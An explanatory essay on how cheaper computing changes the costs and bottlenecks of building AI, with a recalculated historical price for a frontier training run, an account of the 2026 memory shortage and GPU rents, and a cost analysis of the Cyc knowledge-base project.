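# Moore's Law and the changing cost of building AI: when hardware stops being the bottleneck

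## Moore's Law, cost shares and what makes an input a bottleneck

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, at first every year and later about every two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, made the observation in 1965. People have since extended the name to most of the ways computing has become cheaper. Skilled labor has not become cheaper in the same way. Anyone who builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system pays for both, so the long fall in the price of computing changes each one's share of the total cost. Separately, it may also change which one limits progress.

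### Three meanings of one law

Moore's argument started from cost. An integrated circuit puts many components, such as transistors and resistors, on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, pointed out that a simple circuit needs about the same silicon and packaging however many components it holds, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. Past a certain number, defects ruin more of the circuits and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore estimated that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. His evidence was a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction.

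Ten years later, Moore (1975) separated this growth into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown by a factor of about 65,000 since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better design, which wasted less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components. Moore saw no reason for the trends in chip area and line width to change, but he thought better design could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s.

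All of that concerns the number of components per chip (today usually transistors), which is different from the cost of each component. In his 1965 article, Moore expected the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component to grow from 50 to about 1,000 by 1970, and the cost of each component to fall to a tenth. A chip with twenty times as many components, each at a tenth of the cost, costs twice as much. Intel's *Press Kit* states that the number of transistors doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If the cost of a chip stays the same, each doubling halves the cost per transistor. But a manufacturer can also double the count by selling a chip twice the size at twice the price, which leaves the price per transistor unchanged.

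The quantity that matters most for AI is a third one, calculation per dollar, or price-performance. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and price-performance is a chip's peak number of FLOP per second divided by its price. It improves when transistors get cheaper or switch faster, and when designs devote more of the chip to the arithmetic a buyer wants, though a seller with little competition can keep part of the improvement as profit. Most AI developers use graphics processors (GPUs). *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that their price-performance doubles about every two and a half years. The amount of calculation a dollar actually buys is the peak price-performance multiplied by the fraction of the peak that the chip reaches in practice, which Epoch AI took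 to be 35%, and by the chip's working life, which it took to be two years.

### What a builder pays for

Developers build a modern language model in two stages. In the first, bulk training, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to its internal numbers so that it predicts the next word better. In the second, post-training, people write good answers for the model to imitate or pick the better of two answers, and the model practises on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test. Bulk training mostly requires computation and text. Post-training also requires computation, but it relies much more on what particular people know.

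The first costs to count are hardware and energy. A project rarely uses up the machines it runs on, so it should be charged an amortised cost, the share of the purchase price equal to the share of the machines' life it uses. Suppose a developer buys a thousand accelerators, chips built for the calculations AI needs, at $20,000 each, for a total of $20 million. A training run that occupies them for three months of a two-year life is charged an eighth of that, or $2.5 million. The electricity cost is the number of chips multiplied by the power each draws, the hours they run and the price per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI judged electricity less significant than hardware and left it out of its estimates.

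Compute means the calculation itself and the hardware time that supplies it, and builders need it for more than the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of AI systems that help to improve AI, distinguishes training compute from the compute that researchers use for experiments and from the compute that runs AI systems as research assistants. It cites an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

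Data is the text, images and recordings that a model learns from. Much of it is free or nearly free because people produced it for their own reasons. Knowledge elicitation is needed when developers have to ask people for what they know, through interviews with experts, hand-written rules, labels on pictures, demonstrations or grades. A medical textbook that a developer copies into a training set is data, while a diagnosis that a developer pays a doctor to write is elicited knowledge. The distinction is not always clear, but the two differ greatly in price.

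Another input is research labour, the people who design the system and decide which experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues note in passing that this input makes AI research spending hard to measure over time. No ready-made price index fits, because compute prices fall rapidly and wages do not.

Algorithms differ from the other inputs because a builder can hardly order a better one from a supplier. Researchers produce better algorithms using labour and experimental compute, and reusing them costs nothing. In his talk *AI and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) points out that a million workers need a million computers, while one new idea serves any number of people. Better algorithms also substitute for hardware, because they cut the compute needed for a given result. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect put the saving anywhere from 1.5-fold to tenfold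 a year. The range is wide partly because some estimates cover only bulk training and others cover the whole process.

### The largest expense and the bottleneck

It is tempting to read the bottleneck off the accounts, on the theory that whatever costs most must be what holds the project back. Consider a builder who spends well. If the last dollar on hardware improves the system more than the last dollar on labour, the builder moves money from labour to hardware. Each further dollar of hardware then brings a little less, and the builder stops when the last dollar brings the same gain everywhere:

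gain from one more unit of hardware ÷ its price = gain from one more unit of labour ÷ its price

If the project spends 80% of its budget on hardware and 20% on labour, then at the balance point 1% more hardware improves the result four times as much as 1% more labour, but also costs four times as much. The cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to one input, therefore reflects the relative effect of a 1% increase in that input. It gives no reason to put the next dollar into hardware, because at the balance point a dollar of labour would improve the result just as much.

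A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits progress most, and it can be a small share of total cost. A builder can balance spending across inputs only if it can buy more of each at the going price. Suppose only a dozen people know how to keep a very large training run from failing, and all of them have jobs. Their salaries may be a tiny part of the budget, but a project that needs another such expert still has to wait. The same can happen with chips when the manufacturer has sold its output a year ahead, and a developer has to wait even if it has the money.

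There is also a subtler way for a small item to become the limit, which starts from abundance elsewhere. Jones locates the limits to growth in "what's essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write this down as a formula for a whole economy, in which production requires many tasks and no quantity of one can fully replace another. In a simple version with two tasks, a computing task and a human one, the formula becomes:

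1/output = 1/(computing done) + 1/(human work done)

With 10 units each of computing and human work, output is 5. If computing rises to 100, output rises to about 9.1. As computing grows without limit, output approaches but never exceeds 10, the quantity of human work. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive because someone still has to choose which problem to give it.

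In the two-task version, the human share of the cost also rises from 50% to about 91% as computing grows from 10 units to 100. The bottleneck is also the largest expense here, but only because the two tasks are poor substitutes for each other. When inputs substitute easily, the scarcer input's share of the cost falls instead.

### What a fall in the price of hardware does to the bill

The project in the earlier example spent 80 on hardware and 20 on labour. If the price of hardware falls fourfold and the builder still buys the same quantities, hardware costs 20 and labour still costs 20. The total cost falls from 100 to 40, and the hardware share falls from 80% to 50%.

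Few builders would leave the quantities alone after such a change. How far they shift towards the cheaper input depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another when their relative prices change. Call it *s*. It is the percentage rise in the ratio of hardware to labour that follows when hardware becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If *s* stays constant, the quantity ratio is multiplied by (relative price change)^(−*s*). Spending is quantity times price, so:

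new ratio of hardware to labour spending = old ratio × (relative price change)^(1 − *s*)

In the example the old ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, and the relative price change is ¼.

| Elasticity *s* | Hardware per unit of labour | Hardware spending ÷ labour spending | Hardware share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 4 times as much | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 times as much | 16 | 94% |

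When *s* is below 1, the two inputs are complements. The builder buys more hardware as its price falls, but not enough to offset the lower price, so hardware's share of spending falls. When *s* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and the share rises. In the bottom row, hardware takes 94% of spending even though its price has fallen by a factor of four, so the largest expense is not necessarily the bottleneck.

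For capital and labour in general, Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for *s*. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) got strong substitutes from one model and a value near zero from another, so the question remains open. Any single value may also not hold for long. Jones and Tonetti show that once cheap machines begin to take over tasks that people used to do, the elasticity between capital and labour no longer equals the elasticity between tasks. In their accounts of American business, automating more tasks matters far more than improving machines for tasks already automated. They find that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth from then to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is uncertain, since they call the draft preliminary and got their list of automated tasks by querying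 ChatGPT. The mechanism is still plausible, and it means that the rule in the table suits a project whose division of labour between people and machines stays roughly the same.

The rule also fixes only the ratio, not the amount spent. With *s* = 0.5, a builder who keeps the total at 100 spends 67 on hardware, less than the original 80. If cheaper hardware makes the project more attractive and the budget grows past 120, the hardware bill exceeds 80, even though its share has fallen. A bigger hardware bill therefore doesn't prove that hardware and labour are substitutes, since it may just reflect a bigger project.

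Both outcomes have occurred. Jones reports that the share of American GDP paid to computers rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% during the 1990s, then fell from 3% to 2% over the following 25 years even as computers spread everywhere, because their price fell faster than their quantity rose. (Slides he presented in 2026 use a different measure, information technology's share of value added, which gives higher levels, but he explains them the same way.) In AI, the cost of training rose instead. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable systems grew about fivefold annually, while GPU price-performance improved by only about a third annually over roughly the same years, so the cost of a final training run roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022. For the very largest systems, the cost has risen more slowly since 2015, around 1.6-fold a year, though Epoch AI warns that a few exceptionally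 large early systems flatten that trend. The effect of cheaper computation on a project's cost therefore depends on whether its builders keep the savings or buy more compute.

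## One training run priced on the hardware of 1946, 2012 and 2026

Pricing the same job on hardware from different years separates the fall in hardware prices from the growth in how much computing AI builders buy. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a 2026 post by Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson for the research group MIT FutureTech, makes this comparison for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. That is their round figure for a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. Shannon founded information theory in the 1940s, and Claude Opus is a large language model from the AI company Anthropic.

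### Three machines and one run

The machine for 1946 is ENIAC, the first programmable, general-purpose electronic computer. It did about 500 operations a second, so running non-stop for its whole nine-year life, it would have done 1.4 × 10^11. It cost $487,000 to build, and nine years of electricity at full power adds about $237,000. Together these come to $12.3 million in 2026 dollars. The training run would take 704 trillion ENIACs running for nine years and cost $8.6 × 10^21. The post rounds this to $9 billion trillion, about 70 million times today's world GDP.

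In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition system whose success drew researchers towards neural networks and heavy computation. The largest supercomputer in the world that year was Titan. Sixty-seven Titans could have completed the 10^26 FLOP training run in seven years. Titan cost $97 million to build and upgrade, and running it that long would have used about $30 million of electricity. All 67 would have cost $8.5 billion, or $12 billion adjusted for inflation.

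The post's 2026 price is for renting hardware rather than buying it. Nvidia's H100 accelerator chip performs 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour at 40% of its peak speed. The run therefore takes 70.1 million H100-hours, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, and costs $105 million at $1.50 per chip-hour.

| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 | H100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $487,000 | $97 million | $1.50 an hour |
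| Working life | 9 years | 7 years | rented |
| Power draw | 150 kW | 8,200 kW | included in rent |
| Electricity per kWh | $0.02 | $0.06 | included in rent |
| Peak FLOP per second | 500 | 2.7 × 10^16 | 9.9 × 10^14 |
| Fraction of peak reached | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Needed for 10^26 FLOP | 704 trillion machines | 67 machines | 70.1 million hours |
| Cost in 2026 dollars | $8.6 × 10^21 | $12 billion | $105 million |

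### Redoing the division

The cost of the training run fell 719 billion-fold between 1946 and 2012, based on dividing the ENIAC total by the Titan total. The post gives 719 trillion, a thousand times too high, and the error carries over into two later comparisons. The cost fell 114-fold from 2012 to 2026, so the earlier fall was about 6 billion times as large, not 6 trillion as the post states.

The post also compares hardware efficiency with what it calls investment in compute, whose growth it puts at 1.5-fold a year until 2012 and 4.3-fold a year since. Over the 66 years to 2012, the lower rate compounds to about 420 billion-fold. Efficiency therefore outgrew investment by a factor of only 1.7 in that period, not the almost 2,000 the post gives. The error does not affect the post's figure for the years since 2012, when investment outgrew efficiency by a factor of more than six million.

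But the two growth rates have no source, and they can hardly describe spending. Fourteen years at 4.3-fold a year is a 740 million-fold increase, so if a run costs $105 million today, its counterpart in 2012 would have cost 14 cents. The rates look much more like growth in the compute that a training run uses, which Epoch AI put at about fivefold a year for notable systems. If that is what they are, growth in spending is what remains after taking out the gain in efficiency:

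growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in calculation per dollar

By the post's totals, calculation per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.51 a year from 1946 to 2012 and 1.40 a year from 2012 to 2026. Spending per run therefore hardly grew before 2012 (1.5 ÷ 1.51), but has roughly tripled every year since (4.3 ÷ 1.40). The tripling agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate for 2009 to 2022.

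Hardware efficiency has improved nearly as fast per year since 2012 as it did before, although the post gives the impression that it has improved very little. The 114-fold gain since 2012 looks tiny beside the earlier 719 billion-fold gain mostly because it took place over 14 years rather than 66.

### What the comparison distorts

A fourfold error makes no practical difference to the ENIAC figure, because the training run would be unaffordable either way. It matters a great deal to the 114-fold fall in price since 2012, which is also based on a comparison of dissimilar machines.

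Titan's price covers construction and electricity, while the H100's rent also covers the provider's building, staff and profit. Epoch AI puts the purchase price of an H100 in 2025 at $26,000. Spreading that over seven years, as the post does with Titan, gives 42 cents an hour, or about $30 million for the run, before the cost of the rest of the server and the power. But $1.50 was a low rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a page of price data from a firm that analyses the chip industry, gives $2.10 to $2.70 for one-year contracts in April 2026, which would put the run at $147 million to $189 million. The post's assumption that Titan reached 25% of its peak is also weak, because its only support is that two language models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, judged it reasonable. At 50%, the 2012 run would have cost $6 billion.

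The peak speeds also use different number formats, 64-bit for Titan and 16-bit for the H100, which is much less precise. Epoch AI adjusts for this in its own comparisons by multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. That adjustment shrinks the fall since 2012 from 114-fold to about 28-fold. Neural networks train well on short numbers, so the larger figure is arguably the right one for AI, but a factor of four in it comes from lower precision rather than cheaper transistors.

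Counting only FLOP also leaves out memory. ENIAC's electronic memory held twenty ten-digit numbers, so a warehouse of ENIACs could not have stored a language model, let alone trained one.

### Was hardware efficiency the constraint?

MIT FutureTech argues from these totals that hardware efficiency was the binding constraint on AI for most of the past 70 years. No budget could have made up for the hardware of 1946. By 2012 a government or one of the largest companies could have paid for the run, and from then on developers could make up for the remaining shortfall in hardware by spending more. With the corrected rates, the history of spending fits this account well. The post ends with three scenarios for the next decade, which depend on how long spending can keep growing.

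The claim that ideas and data mattered less is harder to establish. The post's evidence is that many of the ideas came early. In 1948 Shannon showed that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the words before it, and he introduced the measure from which today's training scores are derived. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957, and by 1962 he was discussing networks with many layers. Several people found early versions of backpropagation, the method for adjusting the connections in such networks, before it became widely used in the mid-1980s. In a 1990 review of thirty years of neural networks, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr blamed slow computers for keeping the networks small.

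This is good evidence that computing power was a barrier, but weaker evidence that it was the main one, because the calculation leaves out algorithms and data. Even with 10^26 FLOP for free, Shannon would have had no large body of machine-readable text and no working method for training a large network on it. When a project needs all of its inputs, an extreme shortage of one makes it hard to tell how short the others were.

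Because the job is fixed at 10^26 FLOP, the 2012 price is also based on the methods of 2026. Researchers in 2012 would have needed far more computation to reach the same ability with the methods they had. The lowest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected is a 1.5-fold saving a year from better algorithms, which compounds to about 290-fold over 14 years, compared with a 114-fold gain from hardware. Applying that estimate as far back as 2012 is a stretch, but if it is roughly right, better algorithms have contributed more than hardware efficiency during the period when the field grew rapidly.

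The post answers that algorithms and data are themselves products of cheap computing. With faster machines, researchers would have seen sooner which methods worked, and the field would have drawn more people and money. The internet's text exists because computers became cheap enough for many people to own one. The first point is plausible, though nobody can test it by giving researchers in the 1970s better computers. The second is incomplete because people also had to spend time writing the text. The post concedes in a footnote that those hours would be enormously expensive to buy, but leaves them out of the price.

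### Whether hardware is still getting cheaper

Efficiency may have stopped improving on its oldest measure, the cost per transistor. *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, reports that this cost stopped falling in 2011, when manufacturers reached the 28-nanometre generation of chips, and had climbed back to about its 2005 level by the 3-nanometre generation. These figures are estimates from one consultancy, International Business Strategies. If they are right, manufacturers have kept fitting more transistors on a chip, as Moore expected, without making each one cheaper.

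The price of computing as a whole also seemed to be falling more slowly. Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that a tenfold drop, which had once taken about four years, was taking about twelve. She called the data a mess and the conclusion tentative.

Accelerators have done better than either result suggests. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes just under six years.

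Calculation has become cheaper even though transistors have not, partly because designers now use the transistors for the arithmetic AI needs. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the speed of AI chips rose by 36% a year with the number format held at 16 bits. Shorter formats and tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply grids of numbers, added further gains. The chips have also become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but Epoch AI rates its performance at roughly 200 times the P100's.

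The 49% is an average over very uneven progress. Performance per dollar barely moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within about a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. The price of an H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so buyers got most of the gain by moving to a newer chip. The figures use manufacturers' published peak speeds, and they price Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, which overstates those chips' performance per dollar.

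Even as these chips delivered more performance per dollar, buyers' spending on them rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to totals from Epoch AI's table. Since each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much performance by the end of that period, the computing power sold per quarter rose about fortyfold.

### The memory shortage of 2026

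Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025, just before memory drove prices up. An accelerator can calculate only as fast as its memory delivers numbers, and Asterisk reports that over 20 years peak calculating speed rose 90,000-fold while the speed of DRAM, the standard type of working memory, rose only 30-fold. Chip makers narrow the gap with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), layers of DRAM stacked close to the processor. In 2023 the most advanced HBM cost $120 a gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary DRAM.

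In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips had risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The later figure could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if every component's cost were at the edge of its plausible range. The logic circuits, which do the calculating, made up only 13%. Price was one reason for the rise. Another, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, was the growing amount of memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as its predecessors from the H100's generation.

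Memory's 63% is a share of what the chips cost to make. Components cost about $52 billion in 2025, while buyers paid about $196 billion for accelerators that year, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. The two datasets don't cover exactly the same chips, but memory probably made up about a sixth of what buyers paid, and sellers' margins made up a much larger share.

Memory became much more expensive in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) cites the market researcher Counterpoint, which put third-quarter DRAM revenue at just under $200 billion, up 369% from a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. The contract price of one common memory chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Factories were already selling all they could make, so extra demand raised prices but barely increased shipments.

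TrendForce, another market researcher, estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also expects their total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027. Together, these forecasts imply that spending on everything except memory, including processors and buildings, would fall by about a tenth. That seems unlikely during a building boom, so the 68% is better read as a sign that memory's share will rise than as a precise estimate.

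Memory's price and its share of the bill are both rising, as one would expect of complements, because a builder can replace memory with more arithmetic only at the margin. Nvidia is considering one such adjustment, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its planned Rubin Ultra chip would use 8-layer memory stacks instead of 12-layer ones. Each chip would carry a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more chips, though each gigabit would cost 10% to 20% more.

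DRAM prices do not look likely to fall soon. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that quarterly increases will shrink to between zero and 5% by the second half of 2027, partly because long-term contracts cap prices and some buyers cannot pay more. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less over the next two to three quarters.

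### Rents that rise as chips age

Higher memory prices soon affected people who rent computing power. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes how server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost of memory, and how some data-centre operators then delayed or dropped their plans. Fewer new machines came onto the market just as demand for AI services jumped. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and short-term capacity sold out.

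Rents kept climbing through the year. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. Rental measures differ considerably. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that $2.74 with a median advertised price of $3.53. At $2.95, the 10^26 FLOP run costs $207 million, nearly twice the figure in the MIT FutureTech post, and the cost has fallen 58-fold since 2012 instead of 114-fold. The run would have cost about the same in the first half of 2023, when one-year H100 contracts went for $2.70 to $3.40 an hour.

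Rents for newer chips have risen too. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), the rent for a B300 rose from $4.55 an hour in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. A year of progress at 49% would not offset that 70% increase. The rent then fell by 7% after new American export rules left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant for Chinese customers.

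Renting computing power has become more expensive in 2026, which is unusual in the history of computing. The increase may not last, since a shortage gives manufacturers a strong reason to expand. Developers are still buying more computing power despite the higher prices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

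### What a data centre costs

Series such as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) count only the purchase price of a chip and leave out the electricity, cooling and buildings needed to run it. Epoch AI included these costs in a model of a typical American data centre whose computing equipment draws one gigawatt. *The finances of AI* puts the cost at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, was a similar $44 billion up front, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

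Epoch AI converts purchases into yearly charges so that they can be added to running costs. Each charge covers wear and the return investors expect, and comes to 24% of the price for servers and 13% for buildings, which last longer. On this basis, the whole data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. Electricity, at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, accounts for roughly $0.6 billion of that, or 7%. In the MIT FutureTech figures, it was a third of ENIAC's cost and a quarter of Titan's. Owning the equipment is now by far the largest expense in AI computing, and staff, maintenance, water and taxes together cost less than electricity.

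The most important number in the model is therefore how long the servers are worth running. The data centre costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. Rising rents make it worthwhile to run them for longer. In October 2026 Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that even the six-year-old A100, the chip before the H100, cost more to rent than it had in January. A company that bought its chips before the shortage can keep earning money from them and spread their price over more years, while a newcomer has to pay 2026 prices.

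## Cyc: a machine's knowledge written in by hand

Most of the money for the training run in the last section goes to machines that extract what they can from text. Researchers in another AI tradition paid people to write down what they knew in a form a program could use. The largest project of this kind, Cyc, began in 1984 and has taken about 2,000 person-years of work. Because labour was the main expense from the start, Cyc is a good test of what cheaper hardware does for a project that mostly needs people.

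### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's rules of thumb to new cases. It stores these as if-then rules, and a general program called an inference engine chains them together until it reaches a conclusion. One of the first expert systems, Dendral, worked out the structure of a molecule from measurements of the fragments it broke into. Its rules captured what chemists know about where molecules break, such as that a protein may well split at the bond between two amino acids but is unlikely to split at a double bond between carbon and oxygen.

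Chemists had no list of such rules, so a knowledge engineer had to interview them about worked cases, turn their answers into rules and run the program. When the program got a case wrong, the engineer asked what the rules had missed, and the expert often remembered an exception. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped build Dendral, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The work was slow because experts often can't explain how they solve a problem, and because the engineer had to learn enough of the field to ask good questions. Each new rule could also interfere with existing rules.

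The computer scientist Douglas Lenat estimated that a useful expert system took about ten person-years to build. The effort could be worthwhile, as one system saved the computer maker DEC $40 million a year. But each program contained no knowledge outside its field. Lenat liked to tell of a medical system that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had entered its reddish spots. Anyone building a system for another field had to start the interviews again.

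### Writing down common sense

Lenat's remedy was to write down common sense once, for every program to share. He started Cyc at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that American companies had set up in response to Japan's computing programme. Cyc contains facts such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts (Lenat, 1995). Books rarely state such things, because readers already know them.

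Each of these statements is an assertion, which Cyc's staff write in formal logic. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, a defence of the project that Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, give this one:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

Here x is the parent, y is the child, and the arrow means "implies," so the rule means that parents love their children. With five more rules, the inference engine can conclude that someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Those rules are that a daughter is one's child, a first step is an achievement, the achievements of people we love make us happy, happy people smile, and anyone who sees an event knows who did what.

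To find such rules, staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but it would refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". Readers can tell because they know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff member then made the rule as general as possible, perhaps "animals have heads", and added related facts, such as that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it. One software tool suggested broader versions of a rule, and another detected contradictions with what Cyc already contained. Staff often resolved these contradictions by limiting each rule to a context, such as a period of years. They checked every assertion by hand before entering it.

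A well-chosen rule could save Cyc's staff a lot of work. Cyc would have needed about a hundred million rules of the form "no moose is a mouse" to tell apart any two of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Staff instead linked it to the standard biological classification and added the single rule that two groups don't overlap unless one contains the other.

### Forecasts and totals

Lenat and two colleagues published the first plan for Cyc in 1985. Staff would encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, mostly by copying and editing the encodings of earlier articles. A typical article took about a person-day to encode, so the three expected the work to take 150 person-years. After that, Cyc would know enough to learn by reading.

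The estimate soon grew, because the team realised that Cyc mainly needed what encyclopedias leave out. In 1991, when Cyc had about a million facts, Lenat expected the turning point to come at about 10 million, in 1994 or 1995. The team estimated that each rule took 80 minutes of work, including elicitation and testing. If facts took as long, the missing nine million would have needed 12 million hours, or 6,000 person-years, so the date was realistic only if Cyc soon began adding most of the facts itself. In 2001 Cyc still had only 1.5 million assertions, partly because staff had spent 100 person-years re-entering old ones in a more expressive logic. Lenat then predicted that volunteers on the internet would help bring the total to 100 million by 2007.

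*Cyc*, Liu's 2025 obituary of the project, gives final totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat also gave the 30 million figure in a 2022 history, and Lenat and Marcus confirm the person-years. By 2001 the project had used an estimated 500 person-years and $50 million. Subtracting these from the final totals gives the middle column below, which assumes a 2,000-hour working year.

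| | To 2001 | 2001 to 2022 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 1.5 million | 28.5 million | 30 million |
| Person-years | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Cost | $50 million | $150 million | $200 million |
| Cost per assertion | $33 | $5.30 | $6.70 |
| Working time per assertion | 40 minutes | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

The cost is the least certain part. Cycorp, which Lenat founded in the mid-1990s to continue the work, claims that $100 million went into Cyc in the project's first decade. If so, the early assertions cost at least $67 each on average.

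The cost per assertion fell about sixfold after 2001, but faster computers explain little of that. At the rates in the last section, calculation per dollar improved about 2,700-fold between 2001 and 2022. If assertions had become cheaper at the same pace, one would have cost about a cent. Staff had better tools, but the kind of knowledge they entered probably mattered more. For a database on terrorism that Cycorp built in the 2000s, a lightly trained specialist could fill in forms with facts such as the year a group was founded, entering up to 100 assertions an hour. At Cyc's average cost of $100,000 per person-year, that is as little as 50 cents each. Copying a known fact is much quicker than working out common-sense knowledge, such as what everybody knows about heads.

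Cheaper hardware could save the Cyc project little money. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc answers a vast range of common-sense questions almost instantly on an ordinary laptop. No amount of computing could replace the people writing its rules, so the elasticity of substitution between hardware and labour was near zero.

Computing power could not replace human work on Cyc's reasoning either. Cyc originally had a general theorem prover that could in principle tackle any question, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Lenat's team switched it off around 2013. By then they relied on specialised reasoning modules, whose number grew from 20 in 1989 to over 1,100. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, staff questioned human experts, much as Feigenbaum had. They showed the experts Cyc's chain of reasoning and asked how they avoided so many steps. The answer often became a new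 module.

### Can elicitation scale?

Cyc's history is the standard argument that builders cannot get a machine's knowledge by asking people for it. Each assertion takes minutes of skilled work, and skilled work doesn't get cheaper. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and reporting chains grew longer. Skilled labour was therefore a bottleneck that a bigger budget could not have done much to relieve.

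This explains why Cyc was slow, but not why it failed. Cyc passed the 10 million facts that Lenat had once thought sufficient. In 2015, when it had 15 million assertions, he considered it 95% of the way to learning for itself. It now has twice as many and still cannot learn by reading. The price wasn't prohibitive either, since $200 million is about what the 10^26 FLOP training run costs at the highest rents of 2026. Either common sense requires far more assertions than Lenat thought, or much of what people know can't be expressed in sentences of logic. If the second explanation is right, Cyc's failure is little evidence against other forms of elicitation, such as the answers and grades that AI companies now buy from experts.

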